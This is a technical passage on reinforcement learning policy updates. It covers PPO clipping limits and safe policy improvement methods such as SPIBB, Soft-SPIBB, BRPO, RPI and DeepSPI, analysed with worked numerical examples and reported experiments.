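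A cap on the ratio also slows the growth of rare actions that really are good. With c_max = 1.5, an action that starts at 1% passes 50% on the tenth update (ln 50/ln 1.5 = 9.6), when it reaches 57.7%. After that, the lower limit is the tighter one, because the other action can lose at most half of its probability per update, and passing 90% takes 13 updates in total. If the action starts at one in a million, passing 50% takes 33 updates under the ratio limit and six under a KL(new‖old) limit of 0.05.

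These counts assume that the action looks best in every batch. With limits of 0.5 and 1.5, one good batch followed by one bad batch leaves a rare action with 75% of its starting probability. To avoid losing probability in a typical run, the action has to look best in at least 63% of batches. Suppose it is truly better by 0.1, each batch has 1,000 visits and returns have a standard deviation of 1. The action then looks better in only 62% of batches at first, so in a typical run it slowly loses probability, and its estimates become even noisier. A lower limit of 0.67, the reciprocal of 1.5, would remove this drift.

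The slow pace does give the agent more evidence before it commits to an action. If each batch has 1,000 visits and the estimates keep favouring the action, the agent samples it about 1,130 times before the update that takes its probability past 50%. The count is 270 under the total variation limit and ten for an exact maximiser of PPO's objective.

Clipping has a similar drawback when updates stop at the edge of the range. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training language models, points out that with a clip range of 0.2, an action with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% in one update, while an action at 90% is effectively unconstrained because its limit is 108%. At that rate, an action takes 22 updates to go from 1% to more than 50%. *DAPO* raises the upper clip range to 0.28, which reduces this to 16 updates.

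With a fixed clip range, PPO can settle on an inferior action. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization*, analyse a simplified version of PPO that updates after each sampled action. In their example, three actions have rewards of 1, 0.5 and −50 and initial probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%. The agent samples the second-best action more often than the best one, and each sample also raises its probability by more, because the allowed increase is proportional to the old probability. After one update, the expected probability of the best action falls from 20% to 17.6%. In trials on this problem and on one with continuous actions, about 30% of runs got stuck on an inferior action. Max-Reroute avoids this particular failure if its estimates are right, because it ranks all the actions before moving any probability.

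Wang and colleagues widen the clip range for rare actions as far as a KL(old‖new) limit allows. Li and colleagues also convert a divergence limit into a ratio range, and *DCPO* (2025) widens the range so that the allowed absolute change in probability stays roughly constant. All three allow larger ratio changes for rare actions, whose value estimates tend to be least precise. If the allowed absolute change is exactly constant, the error factor grows in proportion to 1/β, as it does under a total variation limit.

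The extra freedom can improve performance. Li and colleagues trained four language models on mathematics problems with GRPO, a variant of PPO that estimates advantages by comparing several answers to the same question. The actions are tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. Replacing the fixed clip range with one derived from a KL(old‖new) limit of 0.05 raised average accuracy on three competition tests from 17.6% to 22.0% for one 3-billion-parameter model, and by 2.4 to 3.3 percentage points for the other three. Under the fixed range, about a fifth of all clipping for the 3-billion-parameter model came from the upper limit on tokens with a probability below 20%, and up to 60% did early in training. Rewards in such training typically come from checking the final answer, so these results reveal more about the drawbacks of a ratio limit than about its value when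 estimates are systematically wrong.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ratio clipping restricts the wrong changes. Raising a token's probability from 0.01% to 1% gives a ratio of 100, far outside the clip range, even though the probability rises by less than one percentage point. Lowering a token's probability from 99% to 80% gives a ratio of 0.81, inside the usual range, even though the probability falls by 19 points. They therefore replace the ratio test with a limit on total variation or KL divergence.

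The error factor ranks these two changes in the opposite order, at 0.98 for the rare token and 0.036 for the common one. Qi and colleagues start from a bound that penalises the shift in behaviour, and under that bound the 19-point change to the common token is more serious. If the main danger is a badly estimated value, the change to the rare token is about 27 times as risky, measured by variance.

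## What can be guaranteed from a fixed dataset?

The reroute constraint limits the damage from value errors, but it doesn't give a probability that the new policy is at least as good as the old one. Anyone who wants to change a gas turbine's controller will want to know that probability first, and may have only recorded data to work with.

### The margin and the failure rate

Suppose the old policy β has collected a dataset and nobody can collect more. The user chooses a margin ζ and a permitted failure rate δ (no longer a KL limit). An algorithm solves the safe policy improvement problem if it returns a policy π with

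Pr( J(π) ≥ J(β) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability is over random draws of the dataset. If β collected many datasets of the same size and the algorithm ran on each, at most a share δ of the resulting policies would fall short of β by more than ζ. An algorithm that always returns β meets this condition, so the guarantee is only useful if the algorithm also improves on β.

In principle, one could choose the policy with the best worst-case improvement across all environments compatible with the data. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* cites a proof that this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves large cases in reasonable time. Practical methods therefore produce policies that may fall short of this optimum.

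### Testing a candidate on held-out data

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, test a new policy statistically before anyone uses it. The user sets the lowest acceptable return, for example the old policy's. The algorithm then works in three steps:

1. Set aside four-fifths of the runs as a test set. In the rest, search for the policy with the highest predicted return among those likely to pass the test.
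2. On the test set, compute a lower bound on this candidate's return that holds with probability 1 − δ.
3. Return the candidate if the bound is high enough. Otherwise, report that there is no solution.

Only one candidate policy may be tested, because testing more can raise the chance that a bad one passes. If two bad policies each have a 5% chance of passing, that chance can be 10%, and a search may consider thousands of policies.

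The candidate has never run, so the algorithm estimates its return from the old policy's runs. It multiplies each recorded return by the product of the probability ratios along that run, a technique called importance sampling. This estimate is correct on average but very noisy. For the delivery robot's misled policy, which always takes the yard and the ramp, a ramp run has a weight of 1/(0.1 × 0.1) = 100. If one of 80 test runs goes up the ramp and succeeds, for a return of 0.9, the estimated return is 100 × 0.9/80 = 1.125. Its standard error is also 1.125, so a 95% lower bound from a t-test is negative and the robot keeps its old policy.

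The test also usually rejects good candidates when there is too little data. For the policy that always takes the yard and the path, the weighted return is 8 in 9% of runs and zero in the others. The lower bound typically exceeds the old policy's 0.607 only after about 1,100 test runs, although a single run is enough to learn what the path is worth. Long episodes require far more runs. If the candidate always takes an action that the old policy took half the time, only about one run in a million matches it for 20 steps. However, the method needs no model of the environment, and it works even if the agent sees only part of the state.

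Thomas and colleagues compare three lower bounds. The most cautious limits the influence of large importance weights and makes no false assumptions. The t-test assumes that the average is normally distributed, and the bootstrap resamples the data. On Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the cautious bound allowed an improvement after 900 runs, or after 400 when the candidate had to be a mixture with the old policy, as in conservative policy iteration, with cross-validation choosing the mixing weight. With the bootstrap, 50 runs could be enough. In all the experiments, the algorithm accepted a bad policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases, compared with the permitted 5%.

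The permitted error rate, δ, applies to each accepted policy. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* stated that the chance of at least one bad policy over k updates was at most 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected this bound to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. With δ = 5%, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 updates.

### Keeping the old policy where data are scarce

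Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping (SPIBB) uses the data to build a model of the environment, and leaves the old policy alone wherever the model is unreliable:

1. Count how often each action occurs in each state, and estimate the rewards and transition probabilities from the observed frequencies.
2. If an action's count in a state is below a threshold N_min, fix its probability at the old policy's.
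3. In each state, give all the remaining probability to the well-sampled action with the highest estimated value. Evaluate the new policy in the model and repeat until nothing changes.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* illustrates one such step with four actions, and adds a variant that may lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it:

| Action | Estimated value | Data | Old | SPIBB | Variant |
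|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | scarce | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | enough | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | enough | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | scarce | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The fourth action looks best, but neither method gives it more probability.

With a threshold of five, SPIBB would keep the ramp's probability at 10% because the dataset has only one ramp run. The yard has ten runs and looks better than the corridor, so the robot would enter the yard every time, raising its return from 0.607 to 0.666. This holds whether the ramp run succeeded or failed. The variant would also drop the ramp if the ramp run failed, which would bring the return to the best possible 0.72.

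The guarantee starts from the model. With probability 1 − δ, the estimated outcomes of every well-sampled action are close to the true ones. Rare actions might seem to spoil this, since nobody knows their outcomes. But the new policy takes them exactly as often as the old one did, so the proof can treat a well-sampled action and any rare actions that follow it as a single step, whose results the data show directly. This requires that the old policy collected the data. If V_max is the largest absolute value of any state, |S| the number of states and |A| the number of actions, SPIBB meets the safety condition with

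ζ = 4 · V_max/(1 − γ) · √( (2/N_min) · ln(2 · |S| · |A| · 2^|S| / δ) ) − G,

where G is the improvement that the model predicts. If G is larger than the first term, ζ is negative and the policy is better than the old one with high probability. The bound on the model covers all the permitted policies at once, so it still holds for a policy that the algorithm chose using the same data. The variance calculation behind the reroute constraint has no such protection. The variant of SPIBB has no guarantee either.

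### How much data does the guarantee demand?

Leaving out the predicted improvement and solving for the threshold gives

N_min = 32 · V_max² / (ζ² · (1 − γ)²) · ln(2 · |S| · |A| · 2^|S| / δ).

The robot's problem has three states, counting the end of a run, and two actions. No return exceeds 1, so V_max = 1. Here is the threshold for a margin of 0.05 and a failure rate of 5%, followed by the effect of changing one quantity at a time:

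| Setting | Required samples of each action |
|---|---|
| γ = 0.9, ζ = 0.05, δ = 5%, three states | 9.7 million |
| Failure rate of 0.5% | 12.6 million |
| 30 states | 37 million |
| Margin of 0.025 | 39 million |
| γ = 0.99 | 970 million |

The threshold grows slowly as the required confidence rises, because δ is inside the logarithm. Halving the margin quadruples the threshold, and for large problems it grows in proportion to the number of states. The robot goes up the ramp in 1% of runs, so it would need almost a billion runs before it could change how often it does so. By comparison, about 740 runs up the ramp are enough to estimate the ramp's success rate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

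Scholl and colleagues did the same calculation for Wet Chicken, a standard test problem in which a boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall and returns to the start if it goes over. The problem has 25 states and five actions. With γ = 0.95, V_max = 20, a margin of 8 and a failure rate of 5%, the threshold is about 2.07 million samples per action. (They print 1.83 million, which corresponds to a failure rate of 95%.) Even with that many samples, the guarantee would allow the return to fall from the old policy's 29.5 to 21.5, only slightly above the 20.7 from choosing actions at random.

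In practice, people pick a much lower threshold by trial and error. Scholl and colleagues found that a threshold of seven worked best for SPIBB on Wet Chicken. At that threshold, the first term of the guarantee allows a loss of about 4,300, although returns in this problem never exceed 80.

Tighter bounds help most in large problems. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) cites an earlier bound that replaces the logarithm with ln(8 · |S|² · |A|² / δ). This lowers the threshold for Wet Chicken only to 1.2 million, but with 1,000 states and five actions, the logarithm falls from 705 to 22.

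### Spending a budget of change

SPIBB treats an action with one sample fewer than the threshold as completely unknown. Soft-SPIBB, the method that Nadjahi and colleagues proposed, replaces the threshold with a budget B for each state:

Σ u(s, a) · |π(a|s) − β(a|s)| ≤ B.

Here u(s, a) is a bound on the estimation error that shrinks with the inverse square root of the action's count. The same change in probability therefore uses more of the budget for a rare action than for a well-sampled one. SPIBB is the special case in which u is infinite below the count threshold and B/2 above it. The exact version of Soft-SPIBB solves a linear program in every state. A faster approximate version moves probability from the action with the lowest estimated value to the one with the largest gain per unit of u, until the budget runs out.

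If u is one over the square root of the count, it is 0.11 for the corridor, 0.32 for the yard, 0.33 for the path and 1 for the ramp. A budget of 0.2 lets the robot move 47 percentage points of probability from the corridor to the yard, but only 15 from the path to the ramp. If the ramp run succeeded, the return falls from 0.607 to 0.591, and if it failed, the return rises to 0.669.

The budget B directly limits the improvement penalty. If no value error exceeds u(s, a) times the largest absolute return G_max, the loss due to these errors is at most B · G_max in any state, and the total loss is at most B · G_max/(1 − γ). This bound also holds for a policy chosen from the same data, without the exponential term 2^|S|. But it requires the new policy to be at least as good as the old one in every state under the old policy's estimated values. One round of improvement ensures this, but Soft-SPIBB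 normally runs many.

Nadjahi and colleagues offered a second proof for the version with many rounds. It assumes that the average error bound u at the next step of a run is less than 1/γ times the current u. Scholl and colleagues showed that this assumption fails in very simple problems. Suppose an action with 100 samples leads to four equally likely states. Each state has about 25 samples, so u doubles, while γ = 0.95 allows growth of about 5%. Two equally likely outcomes break the assumption for any γ above 0.71. Scholl and colleagues also found no randomly generated problem with γ above 0.6 in which the assumption held everywhere.

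The original Soft-SPIBB therefore has no valid safety proof. Scholl and colleagues repaired the first argument by estimating the old policy's values by averaging recorded returns, and requiring the new policy to be no worse than the old one in any state, according to those estimates. The repaired algorithm is safe if the returns are independent.

### Lower the uncertain values, or restrict the policy?

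Scholl and colleagues divide methods for safe policy improvement into two classes. One class lowers the estimated values of uncertain actions and then optimises freely. The other, which includes SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB, restricts the set of policies without changing the value estimates.

The simplest method in the first class is RaMDP, which subtracts κ/√N from the reward of an action with N samples. Its weakness is that κ is hard to choose. If the robot's ramp run succeeded, any κ below 0.27 leaves the ramp looking best, and the return falls to 0.18. Any larger κ makes the whole yard look worse than the corridor, and the return is 0.600. No value of κ makes the robot take the path. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* reports a similar effect in a 5 × 5 grid world, where RaMDP did very well on average at κ = 0.003 but behaved like an ordinary greedy method at 0.002 and ignored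 the goal at 0.004.

The grid-world experiment repeated everything from data collection to evaluation of the new policy 100,000 times per setting. The greedy method improved on the old policy on average, but its worst 1% of trials were sometimes disastrous even with very large datasets, because the old policy took some actions so rarely that they still had only one or two samples. Even at its best setting, RaMDP had some catastrophic trials with small datasets. The SPIBB variant outperformed the old policy even in its worst 1% of trials.

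The quality of the old policy also matters. On random problems with 50 states, when the old policy was not much better than chance, the greedy method and RaMDP were safer than SPIBB on small datasets and performed better on average. When the old policy was close to optimal, only SPIBB and its variant were safe in the worst 1% of trials.

The variant was usually safer than SPIBB, despite having no guarantee. A sensible old policy tends to avoid bad actions, so the actions it rarely takes are often bad, and dropping them is likely to help. When a random policy collected the data instead, SPIBB did slightly better than the variant.

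Scholl and colleagues ran 10,000 trials per method on similar random problems and on Wet Chicken. Methods that lower the values generally had the best average returns, especially with plenty of data. Methods that restrict the policy did better in the worst 1% of trials, except on the random problems with large datasets. There, the best method was DUIPI, which estimates the variance of each action value and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation. Among the restricting methods, a new variant of Soft-SPIBB that counts only increases in probability against its budget came first on both measures, and the two SPIBB methods came last. The repaired Soft-SPIBB did slightly worse than the original, so the gap in the original's proof did not appear to hurt performance in these experiments.

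We can't use these rankings to judge the guarantees, because Scholl and colleagues tuned every method for performance. For Soft-SPIBB, they set δ to 1, so the guarantee holds with a probability of at least zero.

They then repeated the Wet Chicken test with settings that give meaningful guarantees. They left out SPIBB because of its enormous threshold. The table shows the average return in the worst 1% of trials, where the old policy has a return of 29.5 and the best possible is 43.1:

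| Recorded steps | Repaired Soft-SPIBB | Same, using measured variance | DUIPI | Return guaranteed by DUIPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

Both versions of Soft-SPIBB guarantee a return of 21.5. Using the measured variance of the returns more than doubled the improvement here at a million steps, although it had not helped significantly in the performance-tuned tests. DUIPI's much stronger guarantee is less rigorous, because it assumes normally distributed action values, ignores correlations between them and approximates how errors spread from state to state. No policy fell below its guaranteed return in any trial, which suggests that the bounds are loose. But a million steps is a lot of data for 25 states, and with 50,000 steps no method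 raised the worst-case return by even one point.

### Getting more out of the same data

SPIBB learns about each action separately in each state, even when the same physical process governs them all. Engelen and colleagues assume that the user knows which transitions share the same probabilities, but not the probabilities themselves. On an icy grid, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same in every square. Their version of SPIBB pools the counts of actions that share probabilities. If the robot served 50 yards with identical ramps and had tried each ramp once, every ramp would have 50 samples instead of one. The guarantee still holds because the pooled samples are repetitions of the same experiment.

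They also remove some actions before looking at any data. For each state, they calculate the return that the agent can guarantee even if every chance event has its worst outcome. They remove any action that would yield less than this even if every chance event had its best outcome, because no optimal policy would take it. A more precise test, which uses a general-purpose solver to account for the unknown probabilities, was too slow to be practical. One solver took six hours to establish that a single action in a grid world could not be removed, and another had not produced an answer after 12 hours.

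Engelen and colleagues ran each test 1,024 times. Pooling reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100 in a grid world and in a game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. Removing actions reduced it by a factor of up to 100 in the two environments where it had an effect, a taxi task and a version of Pac-Man. Combining both methods on the taxi task gave the largest reduction.

Pooling lets one wrong estimate affect many states. In three environments, some trials ended with a policy worse than the old one, and the drops in performance were larger than with ordinary SPIBB. Engelen and colleagues point out that every drop was within the permitted margin, but this is weak reassurance because the margin for the taxi task was about 2,895. Raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 samples in rock-paper-scissors suppressed the problem and kept the savings.

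SPIBB copies the old policy wherever data are scarce, so it also inherits any dangerous behavior from that policy. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) therefore adds a shield, a filter that removes dangerous actions. The user specifies which states are unsafe, which are targets and which transitions are possible. The method uses the data to calculate an interval for each transition probability, such that all the intervals are correct simultaneously with high probability. It then finds the worst-case chance that an action leads to an unsafe state before the target, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. If this chance reaches a threshold θ, the shield removes the action and divides its probability equally among the remaining ones. SPIBB then improves this filtered policy, so its margin applies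 to the filtered policy, not the original one.

Galesloot and colleagues compared SPIBB and DUIPI with and without the shield on four tasks, with 1,000 trials each. The shielded versions reached the same performance with less data, although the paper doesn't report how much less overall. The gains were generally larger in the worst 1% of trials than on average. In a Pac-Man maze with 118,000 states, the shielded methods had higher returns in their worst 1% of trials than the unshielded methods had on average, for every dataset size.

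Some of this advantage probably comes from information the user gives the shield. In the random problems, which have 50 states, an action with fewer than five samples gets intervals so wide that they barely constrain its transition probabilities. The shield then relies mainly on the user's information about which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, which the unshielded methods don't have. More data can even make the filtered policy worse, because as the intervals narrow, more actions pass the fixed threshold, including riskier choices of the old policy that the shield had blocked.

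The threshold also applies to each action separately, regardless of the risks the agent has already taken. With θ = 20%, the shield allows an action with a 10% risk if the agent can avoid danger afterwards. It therefore allows every action of a policy that takes ten such risks in a row, although that policy ends in an unsafe state 65% of the time.

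## Do error-aware updates keep their guarantees with neural networks?

SPIBB's visit counts are of little use in an Atari game, where almost no state occurs twice. With a threshold of five samples, the method would copy the old policy nearly everywhere. Four methods replace the count with something a neural network can compute. Each comes with a theorem, but none of the neural-network versions their inventors tested meets the theorem's conditions.

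### A separate weight for each action

Conservative policy iteration uses the same mixing weight everywhere. Sohn, Chow and colleagues (2020), in *BRPO*, let the weight vary with the state and the action. Their method, Batch Residual Policy Optimization (BRPO), learns from a fixed dataset and produces the policy

π(a|s) = (1 − λ(s, a)) · β(a|s) + λ(s, a) · ρ(a|s).

Here ρ is a learned candidate policy, and λ is a confidence between 0 and 1. In each state, the confidences must keep the action probabilities summing to 1.

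BRPO chooses ρ and λ by maximising a lower bound on the improvement:

J(π) − J(β) ≥ 1/(1 − γ) · [G − γ/(1 − γ) · D₁ · W].

G is the average of Σ (π − β) · A_β over the old policy's visits, as in TRPO's surrogate. D₁ is the average of Σ |π − β| over the same visits. W is the average of Σ |π − β| · |A_β| over the old policy's visits when it starts from the state that makes this average largest. The usual trust-region penalty uses the largest expected advantage in any state, so this penalty can allow larger steps. The agent can also estimate G, D₁ and W from old data alone.

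That last property does not hold in general, because the printed bound fails in a simple case. Suppose the old policy almost always stops at once, and continuing gives a reward of −1 per step. With γ = 0.9, a new policy that always continues loses 10, but the loss permitted under the bound is only about 2.8. The bound fails because W is calculated by following the old policy, which stops after one bad step. It would hold if W were calculated by following the new policy, but the agent has no data from that policy yet.

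Finding the worst starting state is impractical in large problems, so BRPO loosens the bound further by averaging W over the usual starting states. For the delivery robot's misled greedy policy, the loss is 0.18 under the resulting objective, even with exact advantages, while the true loss is 0.427.

BRPO's limits vary from action to action, but they are not error-aware. Sohn and colleagues intend λ to reflect how far the data support a change, but its formula contains only the two policies and the estimated advantages. How often a state appears in the data affects the gain and the penalty there equally, so it doesn't affect whether a change is worthwhile. In the misled robot's data, the ramp appears to beat the path by 0.2, and the yard appears to beat the corridor by 0.138. The objective therefore favours the move to the ramp over the move to the yard, even though the ramp estimate rests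 on one run and the yard estimate on ten.

A tabular version would at least set λ to zero for actions missing from the data. Sohn and colleagues consider this too cautious and train a network to predict λ outside the data, using the nearest recorded state as a guide. They acknowledge that with neural networks, alternating between gradient steps on ρ and λ may not reach even a local optimum, so they make further approximations and use closed-form solutions for each.

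Sohn and colleagues ran experiments on three small control tasks: balancing a pole, swinging up a two-link arm and landing a spacecraft. For each task, they trained a policy to 75% of the best performance, then recorded five datasets of 100,000 steps with increasing amounts of random behaviour. BRPO's average return was higher than the old policy's on all 15 datasets, and the highest of any method on eight. SPIBB did worse than the old policy on four datasets, and Q-learning with a KL penalty did worse on one. BRPO also beat a version with a single constant confidence on 13 of the 15.

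These results suggest that varying the weight helps, although each average covers only five runs and many of the differences are small compared with the spread between runs. Sohn and colleagues also report each method at the settings that performed best in the simulator, and someone with only a fixed dataset could not choose settings this way.

### Values that are never too high

Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues, in *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case*, change the evaluation step instead. Their Reliable Policy Iteration (RPI) looks for an estimate f that never exceeds the true action value. Let Tf(s, a) be the expected reward for action a plus γ times the average of f at the next step under the current policy. RPI considers only estimates that satisfy

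f_prev(s, a) ≤ f(s, a) ≤ Tf(s, a)

for every state and action, where f_prev is the previous estimate. Among those that the network or other function class can represent, it picks the one farthest from f_prev. It then adopts the greedy policy for f.

Eshwar and colleagues give a short proof that f is a lower bound. Applying T to both sides of f ≤ Tf preserves the inequality, so f ≤ Tf ≤ T(Tf), and so on. This sequence converges to the true values, so f can't exceed them. The greedy policy also satisfies f ≤ Tf, so f is a valid starting point for the next round and the bounds never fall. If rewards are never negative, the process can start from f = 0.

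Suppose the robot's network cannot distinguish the path from the ramp and has to give both the same value. An ordinary fit to plenty of data gives about 0.74, so the robot chooses the yard over the corridor, then picks the path or the ramp by chance. RPI can give them at most the ramp's true value of 0.2, which values the yard at 0.18, so the robot always takes the corridor. Its return falls from 0.607 to 0.600, but it avoids the 0.18 it would get by always taking the ramp.

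The guarantee also allows the return to fall in this example, because RPI's lower bound on the old policy's return is only 0.558. A return of 0.600 satisfies the bound but is worse than before. Eshwar and colleagues also limit how far the final policy can fall short of the best one, to 2/(1 − γ) times the largest gap between f and its update. The path's gap here is 0.6, which allows a shortfall of 12 even though no return in this problem exceeds 1.

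The conservative variant, CRPI, mixes the old policy with the greedy one. If α is the weight of the greedy policy and F is the lower bound on the old policy's return, then

J(π) − F ≥ γ/(1 − γ) · αĀ − γ²/(2(1 − γ)²) · α² · D₁ · S + Δ.

Both returns in this bound start from a fixed distribution of first actions. The first two terms are those of Safe Policy Iteration, where Ā is the greedy policy's average advantage and S is the range of its advantages, both calculated from f. D₁ is the average of Σ |π⁺ − β|, where π⁺ is the greedy policy. The new term, Δ, is the average gap Tf − f at the start. This gap is never negative, and it measures at least part of the amount by which f understates the true value.

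A tighter version also uses the gap to choose α. If the greedy policy favours actions that f understates more than others, CRPI takes a larger step, so the approximation error affects the size of the update as well as the guarantee. But Eshwar and colleagues point out that the guaranteed improvement is still measured from F, because the old policy's true return is unknown.

All of this requires exact expected rewards and transition probabilities. If the misled robot calculates T from its own 100 runs, the ramp's expected reward appears to be 1 and RPI accepts that value. The guarantee covers errors caused by a function's inability to represent the true values, but not errors from too little data.

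Eshwar and colleagues also built a version for deep reinforcement learning, which learns from samples and turns the inequalities into penalties in the value network's training objective. Training can violate these penalties, so this version has no guaranteed lower bound. On pole balancing and similar tasks, the estimates still stayed below the true values, and adding the method to two standard algorithms improved both. In the exact setting, RPI learned faster than ordinary and conservative policy iteration on an inventory problem and ended with a better policy. CRPI learned more slowly on a chain of states with sparse rewards, but often found better final policies.

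### The reroute constraint with a learned world model

Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, restrict each update to policies whose probability ratios satisfy

2 − C ≤ π(a|s)/β(a|s) ≤ C, with C between 1 and 2.

This is the reroute constraint with c_min = 2 − C and c_max = C. For example, C = 1.5 keeps each ratio between 0.5 and 1.5. No ratio can differ from 1 by more than C − 1, so the chi-squared divergence is at most (C − 1)² and the earlier bound on damage from value errors applies.

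Delgrange and colleagues also show that, in a finite problem with exact advantages, repeatedly maximising the expected advantage within these limits never lowers the return, which converges to the best possible value. This requires the first policy to give every action a positive probability and the data to cover every state. Max-Reroute performs this maximisation, so the result also applies to it if its two limits add up to 2. Sarafian and colleagues used limits of 0.1 and 2 on Atari, which do not meet this condition.

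For large problems, the guarantee relies on a learned world model. An encoder turns each observation into a compact internal state, and the model predicts the next internal state and the reward. Training measures two average errors over the old policy's visits: L_R for rewards and L_P for transitions. If the encoder stays fixed during the update, the true improvement is at least the improvement that the model predicts minus

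ζ = n · (L_R/γ + K · L_P) · [1/(1/c − γ) + 1/(1 − γ)].

Here n is the old policy's average episode length, c is the largest probability ratio, and K describes how quickly the model's values change between neighbouring internal states.

The theorem requires c to stay below 1/γ. After t steps, the new policy can be up to c^t times as likely as the old one to have followed a particular route, while discounting multiplies the rewards there by γ^t. If cγ is below 1, the combined factor (cγ)^t shrinks as t grows, so the total error stays finite. This condition addresses a weakness of fixed reroute limits, which can allow very large shifts in state visits over a long episode.

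The guarantee requires a very tight limit on policy changes. With γ = 0.99, no ratio may exceed 1.01, so a good action that starts at 1% needs about 390 updates to pass 50%, compared with ten at C = 1.5. The margin ζ can still be large. With episodes of 100 steps, a largest ratio of 1.005 and perfect predictions of transitions, an average reward error of 0.001 gives a margin of 30, while returns cannot exceed 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

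The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, starts from PPO and subtracts the model's prediction errors from each advantage before clipping. It replaces Â with

Â − 0.01 · (reward error) − 0.0005 · (transition error),

where the two weights are those from the Atari experiments. An action therefore looks slightly worse if the model predicted its outcome badly. Putting these errors inside the clipped objective also discourages the encoder from moving the policy outside the ratio limits.

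A small maze shows why the encoder matters. The agent enters one of two corridors at random. At the end, it can move right for a small reward or move up, which brings a large reward in the common corridor and a much larger loss in the rare one. Moving up in both corridors would give a return of about −1.1. PPO's encoder gave both corridor ends the same internal state, so PPO always moved right and got about 4.8. DeepSPI learned to distinguish them and got about 8.0. In this test, Delgrange and colleagues set the clip range to 1/γ − 1, as the theorem requires.

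The Atari experiments with DeepSPI used γ = 0.99 and a clip range of 0.1, which gives C = 1.1. This is well above the limit of 1.01, so the world-model guarantees do not apply. Even with a smaller range, clipping would not strictly enforce the limit. The theorem also concerns improvement predicted by the world model, whereas DeepSPI calculates its advantages from real play.

Delgrange and colleagues tested DeepSPI on randomised versions of 57 Atari games, with eight runs per game. It had higher aggregate scores than both PPO and DeepMDP. DeepMDP trains the same kind of world model but leaves the model's errors out of the clipped objective. In a game-by-game comparison, DeepSPI beat PPO in 41 of 61 environments. This comparison used the highest median score reached during training, so it could not show whether performance later collapsed. A DeepSPI run took about 62 minutes, compared with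 17 for PPO.

DeepMDP is the more informative comparison, because it separates the effect of the clipped errors from the effect of having a world model. DeepSPI's transition errors were significantly lower than DeepMDP's, but its reward errors were not. Delgrange and colleagues also tried DreamSPI, which trains the policy entirely on play simulated by the model, a setup closer to the situation in the theorem. Its median score was below PPO's. The Atari results support DeepSPI as a way to train a network, but they provide little evidence on whether the guarantee is useful.

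### Shrinking uncertain advantages

A KL penalty and an error-aware limit can work in the same formula. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, keep the KL(new‖old) penalty but first shrink each estimated advantage according to its uncertainty. They treat the estimate Â as the true advantage plus noise of variance σ², and assume that true advantages are typically of size τ around zero. The best guess for the true advantage is then τ²/(τ² + σ²) times the estimate, and the update becomes

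π(a) ∝ β(a) · exp( τ²/(τ² + σ²(a)) · Â(a)/T ).

A precise estimate keeps nearly all of its effect, while a very noisy one has almost none. If v(a) is the variance of the error in an action's estimated value, the variance of its advantage is

σ²(a) = (1 − β(a))² · v(a) + Σ β(b)² · v(b),

where the sum runs over the other actions. They matter because the advantage compares an action with the old policy's average.

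Suppose two actions have the same estimated advantage, but one has a much larger value error. The example needs a third action, because advantages average to zero under the old policy. With τ = 0.2 and T = 0.2, the updates are:

| Action | Old probability | Estimated advantage | Standard deviation of value error | Weight | Ordinary KL update | Weighted update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precisely known | 0.20 | +0.3 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
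| Poorly known | 0.20 | +0.3 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Third action | 0.60 | −0.2 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

The ordinary update treats the first two actions alike, while the weighted update further raises the probability of the action whose value is known precisely and barely changes that of the action whose value is poorly known. The temperature T still controls the overall distance from the old policy, as in any KL-penalised method. If all the variances were equal, the weighted update would be an ordinary KL update with a higher temperature.

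The weight also limits the effect of typical errors. An error of one standard deviation changes the exponent by at most τ/(2T), however noisy the estimate is. In the ordinary update, the same error changes it by σ/T, which has no upper limit. If the misled robot's estimate for the ramp has a known standard error of 0.4, the weighted update with τ = 0.2 and T = 0.1 raises the ramp's probability from 10% to 17%, while the ordinary update raises it to 45%. If the ramp run fails, the weighted update lowers the probability to 0.9%, compared with 0.004% under the ordinary update, so the robot is more likely to try the ramp again. Weighting differs from pessimism, which lowers the value of every uncertain action.

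Oren and colleagues prove that the updated policy is always at least as good as the old one according to the estimated values. They also prove that repeated updates converge to the best possible return in a finite problem if the errors are independent, normally distributed with mean zero and known variance, and vanish over time. Neither result bounds the loss from a single update or accounts for the new policy visiting states where the estimates are worse.

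The claim that the update is optimal holds only for a simplified objective. This objective omits a term from the exact version that favours actions with uncertain values, so that the resulting formula can be solved.

Oren and colleagues tested the update on 20 small mazes, adding noise of known variance to the exact values. The update beat every other method tested, including conservative policy iteration and versions that subtract a multiple of the standard error from each value. Its lead grew as the noise increased. This is the ideal case, since the agent knows the variance of every error.

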